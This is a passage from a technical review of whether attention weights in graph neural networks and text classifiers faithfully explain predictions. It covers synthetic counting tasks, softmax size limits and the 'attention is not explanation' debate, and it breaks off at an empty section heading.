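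These tests measure performance over a whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues also define a score for a single node, which is the change in its prediction when one meta-path is blanked out. For their main comparison they used gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to the features entering through each meta-path. They trained each model from 100 random starting points and checked whether a meta-path's gradient-based contribution was larger in runs where it received more weight. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

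| Model | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Variant without edge attention | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The value of 0.07 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jiang and colleagues suggest that edge attention can do some of the selection within each meta-path, so the variant shows the meta-path weights more clearly. This explanation fits the results on DBLP and IMDB but not on ACM, where the variant's correlation was slightly lower.

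Some of the agreement behind the high correlations is built in, because the model multiplies zᵢₘ by βₘ, which makes βₘ a factor in the gradient through a meta-path. A low correlation does not necessarily indicate a problem, since it can arise if the weights barely differ between runs. Jiang and colleagues say that their measure shows consistency, but not necessarily correctness.

*HiSE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks meta-paths without using the attention weights. It feeds a trained model the connections from one meta-path at a time and measures how far the predictions move from those on the full graph. The smaller the change, the higher the meta-path's score. This tests the trained model rather than a new one, but it measures whether a meta-path is sufficient, not whether it is necessary, so two redundant meta-paths both score well. The changes are summed over all nodes of the type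 being classified, so each meta-path again gets a single score for the whole dataset.

The edge attention in the first step may matter less than the choice between meta-paths. *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2022) replaces it with a plain average over neighbours, computed once before training, and keeps a trained step for combining meta-paths. The model was more accurate than earlier ones on five datasets. In Wang and colleagues' earlier tests on DBLP, however, edge attention mattered more, since removing it lowered NMI by 3.8 points, compared with 1.8 for removing the meta-path weights.

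### Weights on successive layers

Attention can also weight the outputs of successive graph layers. The share of the graph that a node's vector covers after k layers depends on where the node is. A few steps from the dense core of a social network reach almost everyone, while the same number of steps from its sparse outskirts may reach only a handful of people.

In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) define the influence of node y on node x as the sensitivity of x's final vector to y's input features, scaled so that all influences on x sum to 1. They prove that, for layers that average each node with its neighbours, the expected influence after k layers equals the probability that a k-step random walk from x ends at y, where the walk may stay in place at any step. The proof assumes that every path through the network's ReLU functions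 is equally likely to be active.

Their remedy, the Jumping Knowledge network, keeps the vectors from all layers and combines them at the end. It can concatenate them, take the maximum of each coordinate or use attention. In the attention version, a recurrent network reads node i's vectors hᵢ₁, hᵢ₂ and so on, in order of depth and in reverse. A trained linear function turns its output at each layer into a score, and a softmax over the layers gives weights αᵢₗ that sum to 1 for each node. The final vector is

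hᵢ = Σₗ αᵢₗhᵢₗ

Unlike βₘ, these weights are specific to one node. They show how far from the node the network gathered the information it used, but not which neighbour supplied it. In ethanol, the end carbon and the oxygen are both one bond from the middle carbon, so the middle carbon's layer weights cannot distinguish them. Xu and colleagues describe edge attention as controlling the direction in which a neighbourhood expands, while their method controls its range. The two can be combined.

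Layer weights must be interpreted carefully even as a measure of distance. Suppose each layer averages an atom's vector with those of its neighbours, and the end carbon's layer weights are 0.1 for the first layer and 0.9 for the second. The table shows how much of the end carbon's final vector comes from each atom's original features.

| Source | First layer | Second layer | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
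| End carbon | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.425 |
| Middle carbon | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.425 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 0.167 | 0.150 |

The oxygen is two bonds away, so only the second layer brings in its features. That layer has 90% of the weight, but the oxygen supplies just 15% of the result because the second layer's vector still consists mostly of features from closer atoms. Removing the first layer's vector from the sum would not remove the information in it, since the second layer's vector is computed from it.

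The paper also gives two versions of the weighted sum. One adds up the layer vectors, as above, and matches the formula in *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.models.jumping_knowledge*, from the widely used software library PyTorch Geometric. The other adds up the recurrent network's outputs. Each output already mixes information from several layers, so a weight in that version doesn't correspond to a single distance.

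Xu and colleagues compared a base network that uses only its last layer with the three ways of combining layers. The figures for Citeseer and Cora, two citation networks, are percentages of correct labels. Those for Reddit posts and protein interactions are Micro-F1 (F1 computed after pooling all labels) times 100.

| Dataset | Base network | Concatenation | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
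| Citeseer | 77.3 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Cora | 88.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 85.8 |
| Reddit | 95.0 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Protein interactions | 69.0 | 69.4 | 71.3 | 81.8 |

Layer attention performed worst on the two small citation networks, probably because it has more parameters to overfit. It performed far better than the alternatives on the protein data, where node neighborhoods vary more. Most of that advantage disappeared when the base network already had edge attention. That network scored 96.8 without layer attention and 96.9 with it.

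The team also mapped which nodes influenced a given node in a trained six-layer model. In a tree-like part of a citation network, the influence stayed within the node's small community, as intended. But the model combined its layers by taking the maximum, so the maps do not show whether attention weights on layers reflect the distances a prediction depends on.

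## When learned attention finds the right nodes: counting tasks with known answers

For most predictions, nobody knows which nodes should get the largest weights. So in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) designed tasks whose answers depend on nodes they could identify in advance. This let them measure whether attention gives those nodes the largest weights and how much the network's predictions improve when it does. Attention trained only on the final answers usually had little effect or made the predictions worse.

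### Three tasks and their correct weights

One task is to count the green nodes in a random graph of red, green and blue nodes. The edges are irrelevant. If there are N green nodes, the correct attention weight is 1/N for each of them and 0 for the rest.

Another task is to count triangles, sets of three nodes that are all linked to each other. A node's correct weight is proportional to the number of triangles it belongs to. If two triangles share an edge, for example, the two nodes on that edge get ⅓ each and the other two get ⅙ each. This task is hard for graph networks, so the team gave each node its number of neighbours as a feature.

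The last task uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The team divided each image into at most 75 patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. Each superpixel is a node with its brightness and position as features, and edges depend on the distance between superpixels. The correct attention is equal on all superpixels that are not black.

In the counting tasks, the training graphs had 4 to 25 nodes, but the test graphs had up to 200 nodes for colours and 100 for triangles. One colour test also included new colours with no green in them. The harder digit tests included added random noise.

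The team scored each set of weights by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen important node gets a larger weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A score of 100% is perfect, and 50% is chance.

The correct weights describe what the task requires, which may differ from what a network does. A network could count the green nodes by subtracting the others from the total, and a faithful explanation would then include the red and blue nodes. The assumption that the two match is weakest for the digits, because black areas carry information too. An empty centre, for instance, helps tell a 0 from an 8.

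### Keeping nodes by rank or by threshold

In these networks, attention comes between graph layers instead of in the readout. It multiplies each node's vector by a softmax weight and removes the nodes with low weights, along with their edges. The rest of the network processes the smaller graph and ends with a sum or maximum readout.

The method builds on top-k pooling, which Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, introduced. Their layer gives each node the score

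yᵢ = hᵢ · p / ‖p‖

where p is a trained vector that plays the role of the context vector and ‖p‖ is its length. The layer keeps the k nodes with the highest scores and multiplies their vectors by σ(yᵢ). With p = (2, 1), the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the earlier example score 1.79, 0.45 and 1.34. If k is 2, the layer keeps nodes 1 and 3 and multiplies their vectors by 0.86 and 0.79.

This multiplication makes it possible to train p. A small change in p usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the selection alone provides no gradient.

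Removing nodes can also break up the graph. If the layer dropped the middle carbon of ethanol, for example, the other two atoms would have no neighbours left. Gao and Ji therefore add links between nodes up to two steps apart before removing any.

Knyazev and colleagues' version of top-k pooling keeps a fixed share of the nodes in every graph. If the share is one half, the layer can keep exactly the four green nodes in a graph of eight, but in a graph of 200 nodes with four green ones, it must keep 96 others as well. Their alternative uses a threshold, keeping every node whose attention weight is above a set value, such as 0.05, so the number kept can vary.

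Removing a node differs from giving it a weight of zero, because the next graph layer adds a trained constant to every node that remains. This constant also helps the network count. If N green nodes each have a weight of 1/N, their weighted colour vectors add up to the same total for every N, but the total of the added constants grows with the number of remaining nodes.

### Counting green nodes in larger graphs

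The table gives the percentage of correct counts for a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), the sum-based network proposed by Xu and colleagues. "Unsupervised" attention learns only from the correct counts, while "supervised" attention is also penalized during training for deviating from the correct weights. For the network without attention, the AUC comes from deleting nodes, as explained below.

| Version of GIN | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large graphs, new colours | AUC |
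|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 96 | 71 | 26 | 99.2 |
| Unsupervised, top-k | 99.6 | 17 | 9 | 75 |
| Unsupervised, threshold | 94 | 13 | 11 | 72 |
| Supervised, top-k | 87 | 39 | 28 | 99.9 |
| Supervised, threshold | 100 | 96 | 89 | 99.8 |

On small graphs, the network could count well even when attention ranked the nodes poorly. On large graphs with new colours, unsupervised attention with a threshold got 11% right, less than half the score without attention. This is close to what guessing would achieve, since there are eleven possible counts. Supervised attention with a threshold raised the score to 89%.

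The two supervised versions ranked the nodes almost equally well, but the threshold version scored 61 points higher on the hardest test. A nearly perfect ranking is therefore not enough if the layer keeps the wrong number of nodes.

Small ranking errors can also reduce accuracy a lot. Knyazev and colleagues found that accuracy rose exponentially with AUC and approached 100% only when the AUC was also close to 100. Even at an AUC of 99, accuracy was noticeably lower. Suppose a graph has 4 green nodes and 196 others, and two of the others rank above all the green ones. Only 8 of the 784 pairs of a green node and another node are in the wrong order, so the AUC is still about 99. But any threshold that keeps all four green nodes also keeps the two wrong ones.

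Triangle counting shows a similar pattern with a stronger network, ChebyGIN, which also combines features from nodes several steps away. On large graphs, its accuracy was 30% without attention, 26% with unsupervised attention and 48% with supervised attention, whose AUC over all the test graphs was 96. With the correct weights supplied directly, accuracy reached 99.4%. However, these weights can reveal the answer, because a node in exactly one of N triangles has a weight of 1/(3N), from which the network could compute N.

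*Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026), a survey, summarises the study as showing that attention can make graph networks more robust to larger and noisier graphs. In the counting tasks, it did so mainly when the team gave the attention layer extra training signals.

### Why the starting point matters

In the colour task, the best scoring vector p points in the direction (0, 1, 0), because only the second feature marks green. Knyazev and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starting vectors. They measured how close each starting vector was to the best direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match. Starting vectors closer to the best direction led to more accurate attention. They never saw unsupervised attention recover from a bad start, but when attention was perfect, the rest of the network could recover from its own bad starting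 values.

The cause is a feedback loop between the weights and the gradients. The layer passes on αᵢhᵢ, so the gradient that reaches the rest of the network through node i is also multiplied by αᵢ. If a green node starts with a low weight, training does little to improve how the network uses that node, so raising its weight would do little to reduce the loss. The network learns to rely on the nodes that already have high weights. A node that the layer has removed passes on no vector, so no gradient flows back through it.

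Good starting points become rarer as the number of features grows. In three dimensions, a random direction has a 25% chance of a cosine above 0.5 with the best direction, but in sixteen dimensions only about 2%. In experiments with more features, most AUC values fell between 60 and 80. Drawing the starting values from a normal distribution with a larger spread raised the chance of success, but it remained low. With supervision, a bad start only slowed training.

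The software library PyTorch Geometric includes a script for this task, Debian's *colors_topk_pool.py*, which trains attention on the correct weights. An optional line sets the starting vector to the best direction. With this line on, the script tests how well the network counts with good attention, but not whether training would have found that attention without it.

### Deleting nodes one by one

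For networks without attention, Knyazev and colleagues calculated each node's importance by deletion. They removed node i from the input graph, ran the trained network again and compared the new prediction yᵢ with the original prediction y:

dᵢ = |yᵢ − y| / Σⱼ |yⱼ − y|

This score includes what node i passes to its neighbours in the graph layers, which the removal effect at the pooling step does not. The table compares the AUC of these scores and of unsupervised attention with a threshold. The stronger network is ChebyGIN for triangles and a simpler relative, ChebyNet, for the other two tasks.

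| Task | Network | Deletion, no attention | Unsupervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green nodes | GIN | 99.2 | 72 |
| Green nodes | Stronger network | 99.8 | 67 |
| Triangles | GIN | 77 | 68 |
| Triangles | Stronger network | 79 | 77 |
| Digits | GIN | 71 | 58 |
| Digits | Stronger network | 72 | 78 |

The colour result matters most for interpretation. Deleting nodes identified the green ones almost perfectly in the network without attention, which had no built-in node weights. The attention network's weights could be read directly but were much less accurate.

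However, the counting tasks favour deletion. If a network counts perfectly, removing one of four green nodes changes the answer from 4 to 3, and removing any other node changes nothing. The deletion scores are then ¼ for each green node and 0 for the rest, which exactly matches the correct attention. The same is true for triangles, because removing a node destroys every triangle it belongs to.

GIN's AUC of 99.2 covers all the test graphs, including those with new colours, where only 26% of its answers were right. Small errors that add up could explain both the high AUC and the wrong counts. If each of 190 non-green nodes wrongly added 0.03 to the count, the total would be 5.7 too high. Removing a green node would still change the prediction by about 1, while removing any other node would change it by only 0.03, so the ranking would remain correct.

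The deletion and attention results here also describe different networks. The network with unsupervised attention removed nodes according to its weights, so those weights may have accurately reflected a poor selection despite their low AUC. Similarly, deletion's AUC of 77 on triangles may faithfully describe a network that counted triangles correctly in only half of the small graphs.

### Mixed results on the digits

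The digit task is the only one where unsupervised attention beat deletion, although only with the stronger network and with AUC values that varied widely between runs. A scoring function with two layers instead of one did much better still. The table gives results for the stronger network, and the AUC in its first row comes from deletion.

| Version | Clean digits | Noisy digits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
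| No attention | 97.4 | 80 | 72 |
| Unsupervised | 94.6 | 80 | 78 |
| Unsupervised, two-layer scoring | 96.4 | 88.4 | 92 |
| Weakly supervised | 95.8 | 88.8 | 96.5 |
| Supervised | 95.4 | 92.3 | 100 |

On clean images, the network without attention was the most accurate. It slightly outperformed a version given the correct attention weights (96.9%), perhaps because the black superpixels help identify the digit. On noisy images, attention helped when it reliably favoured the digit over the background.

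The improvement from two-layer scoring carried over only partly to the colour task. The average AUC rose to 91, but accuracy was only 24% on large graphs and 15% on large graphs with new colours.

### Training attention to match deletion

The correct weights are unavailable for most real data, so the team used deletion scores in their place. This "weak supervision" has three steps:

1. Train a network without attention.
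2. Delete each node of each training graph in turn and calculate the scores dᵢ.
3. Train a second network whose attention weights αᵢ must match these scores as well as help it predict the correct answer.

For a graph with n nodes, the second network minimises

prediction error + (β/n) Σᵢ dᵢ log(dᵢ/αᵢ)

The sum is zero when the weights match the deletion scores exactly, and β sets how much a mismatch counts. Supervised attention uses the same formula with the correct weights in place of dᵢ.

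On large colour graphs with new colours, weak supervision raised the stronger network's accuracy from 11% to 73%, nearly the 75% it achieved with full supervision. In triangle counting, weak supervision raised the AUC over all test graphs from 77 to 88, but accuracy on large graphs was 30%, the same as without attention.

The team also trained on the smaller graphs in three real datasets and tested mostly on larger ones. COLLAB contains networks of scientific collaborators, while PROTEINS and D&D contain proteins that the model must classify as enzymes or non-enzymes. The table shows average accuracy ± standard deviation across runs.

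| Dataset (largest training graph) | No attention | Unsupervised | Weakly supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB (35 nodes) | 65.9 ± 3.4 | 65.7 ± 3.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 |
| PROTEINS (25 nodes) | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 75.6 ± 1.4 | 76.2 ± 0.7 |
| D&D (200 nodes) | 29.7 ± 4.9 | 51.9 ± 5.3 | 54.3 ± 5.0 |
| D&D (300 nodes) | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 77.2 ± 2.9 | 78.4 ± 1.1 |

Weak supervision had the highest average on all four tests, but it beat unsupervised attention by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, considered the variation between runs too large for the improvement to be significant. The largest gain over no attention, on D&D, also starts from a very low score. Always guessing the more common of the two classes gives at least 50%, so 54.3% is not a strong result.

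Weak supervision also turns the attention weights into estimates of deletion effects. The second network produces these estimates in a single run, whereas measuring the effects by deleting each node in turn takes one run per node. But the labels describe how the first network responds to deletion, and the second network may work differently. The absolute value in the formula also discards the sign, so the weights still can't show whether a node raises or lowers the prediction.

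### Thresholds and graph size

Attention trained on small graphs can fail on large ones even if it gives every green node a higher raw score than the others. Suppose five green nodes share one raw score and all the other nodes share a lower one. In a graph of 25 nodes, each green node's attention weight passes a threshold of 0.05 if its raw score is at least about 0.29 higher. In a graph of 200 nodes, the gap must be about 2.57, because the softmax divides the weight among many more nodes. Training on small graphs may never produce such a gap.

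If no node passed the threshold, the pooled graph would be empty. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.pool.topk_pool* prevents this by keeping the node with the largest weight and any nodes tied with it. The threshold can't be the only problem, since unsupervised top-k pooling also failed on large graphs. Even the nodes it keeps have smaller weights on large graphs, so the next graph layer receives vectors with much smaller values than in training. PyTorch Geometric lets users multiply the vectors by a constant after pooling, an option documented as potentially useful for large graphs.

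### An upper limit on every weight

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax weights must shrink as the number of items grows if the raw scores stay within a fixed range. Let all raw scores lie between m and M, and let D be M − m. The numerator of a softmax weight is at most exp(M). The denominator has n terms, each at least exp(m). Therefore

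αᵢ ≤ exp(M) / (n exp(m)) = exp(D)/n

In the earlier example with tanh scoring and c = (2, 1), every raw score is between −3 and 3, so D is at most 6 and exp(D) is at most about 403. In a graph of 4,000 nodes, no weight can exceed about 0.10, however relevant the node is. In a graph of fewer than 403 nodes, the formula gives a limit above 1, which is not useful.

The limit also depends heavily on the size of the context vector. If c has 100 coordinates of 0.1 each, D can be as large as 20, and exp(20) is about 485 million. Trained networks may use much less of the possible range. Veličković and colleagues ran the language model Gemma 2B on a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that D averaged 5.7 across its attention heads. In a head with D = 5.7, no token could get a weight above about 0.07.

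The limit also applies to scoring functions without tanh when only finitely many hidden vectors are possible, as with molecules that have a fixed set of atom and bond features and a maximum number of bonds per atom. After a fixed number of graph layers, each hidden vector depends on one of finitely many neighbourhoods, so a trained network's raw scores have a largest and a smallest value.

The limit applies to single nodes, not groups. With D = 6, if 400 of the 4,000 nodes have the highest possible score and the rest have the lowest, the 400 together get about 98% of the weight. Large graphs are therefore a problem mainly when the answer depends on a few nodes whose number does not grow with the graph.

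### Finding one item among thousands

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The sets used in training had 5 to 16 items each. The items had no links between them, so each set resembled a graph without edges.

| Number of items | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
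| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

At 16,384 items the network did little better than guessing. The team then made the softmax sharper whenever its weights were too evenly spread, without retraining the network. This raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items, but only to 14.0% at 16,384.

Another remedy multiplies the raw scores by s log n, where s is an adjustable constant. The upper limit then becomes n to the power of sD − 1, which doesn't shrink as n grows if sD is at least 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers this remedy for language models that search large document collections. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. Sigmoid gates also avoid the limit, because each gate's value doesn't depend on the number of nodes.

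Weights can also become too uniform when graph size stays the same. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026) studies networks for graphs that change over time and proposes that the gaps between raw scores shrink when new data differ from the training data.

### Larger biological graphs

In *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, Li, Koutra and Yan (2023) tested attention on molecules and proteins 2 to 10 times larger than those used for training. They multiplied each softmax weight by the number of nodes, so that the average weight is 1 in a graph of any size. For the readout, they took the maximum of each coordinate across the nodes.

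Attention without further information did not help consistently. On large graphs, it changed the average F1 score across five datasets by between −4.0 and +2.0 points, depending on the type of network, and lowered it for four of the six types. The scores improved by 3.8 to 8.4 points when the team calculated the attention weights from two facts about each node: whether it belongs to a ring and the average length of its rings.

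These better-performing weights reveal little about individual atoms. They depend only on ring membership and ring length, so a carbon and a nitrogen in the same benzene-like ring get the same weight even if the prediction depends on the nitrogen.

Designs that use attention differently may work better on larger graphs. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained networks to count triangles in graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. GIN failed on the larger graphs, while GPS, which lets all nodes exchange information through attention, maintained its performance. GPS also receives features describing each node's position in the graph, so the comparison does not show how much of its success came from attention.

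## Erasing and replacing attention weights in trained text classifiers

Knyazev and colleagues could check attention against correct answers because they had designed the tasks. With real data, researchers can instead change a trained network's attention weights and see whether its prediction changes. The best-known experiments of this kind used text classifiers, not graph networks, but some tested the tanh layer with a trained context vector that graph readouts adopted from the Hierarchical Attention Network.

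### Erasing one weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, trained Hierarchical Attention Networks and several variants to predict the topics of Yahoo Answers questions and the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They then changed the weights in the last attention layer in three steps:

1. Set one or more attention weights to zero.
2. Rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1.
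3. Run the classifier on the new weighted sum and compare the result with the original prediction.

Erasing attention weights leaves the hidden vectors unchanged, so it measures the effect of removal at the pooling step, not the effect of deleting words from the text. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because the pooled vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur during training.

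The last attention layer of the Hierarchical Attention Network weights sentences, so each erasure removes one sentence vector. The table shows the percentage of test texts whose predicted class changed when the team erased one sentence. They chose the sentence at random, by its attention weight, by a gradient, or by the product of the weight and the gradient. The gradient measures how fast the probability of the predicted class rises with the sentence's weight.

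| Dataset | Random | Largest weight | Largest gradient | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 1.8 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| IMDB | 3.6 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Amazon | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 3.4 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

Erasing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted class about two to five times as often as erasing a random one, so the weights do carry information. But in at least 85% of texts, erasing that sentence didn't change the prediction. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, depending on the dataset. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since any one of several sentences that mention sport may be enough to identify a question's topic.

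The team also measured changes in the class probabilities, which can shift without changing the predicted class. The sentence with the largest weight nearly always had a bigger effect than a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference between their effects was often close to zero.

### Erasing weights until the prediction changes

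A useful ranking should put the inputs that decide a prediction near the top. Serrano and Smith therefore erased weights in the order of each ranking until the predicted class changed, and compared how many erasures each ranking required.

The earlier three-node example shows how the rankings can differ. Its output is 0.616, and a negative output would mean the other class. Node 3 has the largest attention weight, but removing it raises the output to 1.287. The output turns negative, at −1, only after node 1 is also removed. With this linear classifier, the gradient with respect to a node's attention weight is the node's class score, and the product of the gradient and the weight is the node's contribution to the output. Node 1 ranks first on both measures, and removing it alone lowers the output to −0.179.

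The text classifiers showed the same weakness. Sixteen of them had an encoder, a part that mixes information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In all sixteen, texts whose class changed after fewer erasures with the gradient ranking outnumbered those whose class changed after fewer with the attention ranking by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of them, the gradient ranking required fewer erasures for more than half of the test texts. Ranking by the product often required slightly fewer still.

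With every ranking, it often took many erasures to change a text's class, especially in networks that pooled all the words of a text in one attention layer. For several combinations of network, dataset and ranking, at least half of the texts lost all or nearly all of their inputs before the class changed. These figures exclude texts whose class never changed, even when a vector of zeros replaced the pooled vector.

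None of the rankings is guaranteed to give the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the class. Finding that set would require testing every subset, and a text of 16 sentences has more than 65,000. But ranking by the gradient or the product often gave a smaller set than ranking by attention, so in those cases the attention ranking had not given the smallest set. This supports the claim that attention weights are a noisy ranking of the inputs to the attention layer. It doesn't show how well they rank the original words, because the encoder mixes information from different words before the attention layer.

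### Comparing weights with the importance of words

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the words behind a prediction. Most of their networks used a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word and reran the whole network (leave-one-out).

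Their agreement measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of word pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows average τ, with ranges where the two classes of a dataset differ. The simple encoder in the last column processes each word separately.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
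|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Attention weights agree weakly with gradients in the LSTM and much more strongly in the simple encoder. Part of that stronger agreement comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in a network that processes words separately, a word's weight is a factor in its gradient.

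Kendall's τ also counts every pair equally, so the order of hundreds of unimportant words can hide agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores, which are affected by the same noise, generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, instead used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the largest values. In their LSTM networks, attention and gradients correlated at 0.72 on the hockey and baseball posts and 0.80 on IMDB. The choice of measure therefore greatly affects how well attention appears to agree with gradients.

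### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, keeping the hidden vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts this change was small, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight, but the median change was only 0.006.

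Next, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. For classification, they allowed the class probabilities to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the film review, one alternative highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01.

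The exception was when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, where changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because the prediction depends on a few words that are strong evidence of diabetes.

Alternative weights are so easy to find because the weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the output. In the three-node example, this leaves one weight free to vary. Changing the weights from 0.365, 0.114 and 0.521 to 0.539, 0.461 and 0 gives the same output of 0.616, although node 3 goes from the largest weight to none. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 177 of its weights are free to vary.

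The search therefore supports the claim that a prediction is compatible with many heat maps, but it doesn't show that the network's own weights had no influence. In the example, the new weights raise node 1's contribution from 0.730 to 1.077, and a larger negative contribution from node 2 cancels the increase.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) objects that nobody would rely on the alternative weights, because the network never produces them. It instead trains networks whose actual weights can mislead someone who inspects them.

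### Training with equal weights and with new seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that the attention layer and the rest of the network are trained together, so replacing the weights for one text at a time breaks the link between them. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

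They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. The table compares the F1 scores (1 is perfect) of networks that learned their attention weights with those of networks that had to use equal weights.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
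| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Attention made almost no difference on the last two datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them as test cases. One was the set of sports posts, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. But correlations were also weak on the hospital records, where attention helped most.

Shuffling the weights tests whether a trained network relies on them, while training with equal weights tests whether learned weights are necessary. *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (2026) draws the same distinction for graph networks that transform messages with trained matrices. Changing the matrix can ruin a trained network's predictions even if a new network, trained without the matrix, could produce the same scores by learning a different classifier.

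Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network from eight random seeds to see how much its attention weights vary with the seed alone. The weights were quite stable on SST but varied a lot on diabetes records without the diagnosis, so it is less impressive that a search can find very different weights for those records. This variation is also a reason for caution, since a heat map for one of those records may depend on the seed.

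### A network trained to use different weights

To replace the text-by-text search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, it minimises

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. One set of parameters now has to produce the weights for every text, which is harder than choosing them separately. For the same change in predictions, the weights moved less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They could still move a long way. With λ at 0.001, the divergence on IMDB averaged 0.615, not far below the maximum, and the F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network.

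*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that this training is too restrictive, because a network that must copy the original's mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data. The result may also depend on the task, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

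In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter inserted attention weights from different sources into a simpler network that processes each word separately. They kept these weights fixed and trained the rest of the network. The table shows the network's F1 scores for each source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
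| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so ordinary training had placed the LSTM's weights on words that are informative even without their context. The weights from the second network, which was trained to differ from the original, were mostly much worse, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. Anemia was the exception, perhaps because the second network's weights had stayed closer to the original there.

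On IMDB, with the same unusual weights, the second LSTM network scored 0.905 and the simple network only 0.700. An LSTM can carry information from an informative word to the hidden vectors of other words, so a large weight on "was" may pick up information that came from "waste". The simple network can't do this. The transplant therefore tests whether the weights fall on useful words, not whether the original network's prediction depended on them.

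The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether the explanation has to be faithful or only plausible, and that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be concerned about their results. Jain and Wallace concede that a text may have several valid explanations and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

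### Why the encoder matters

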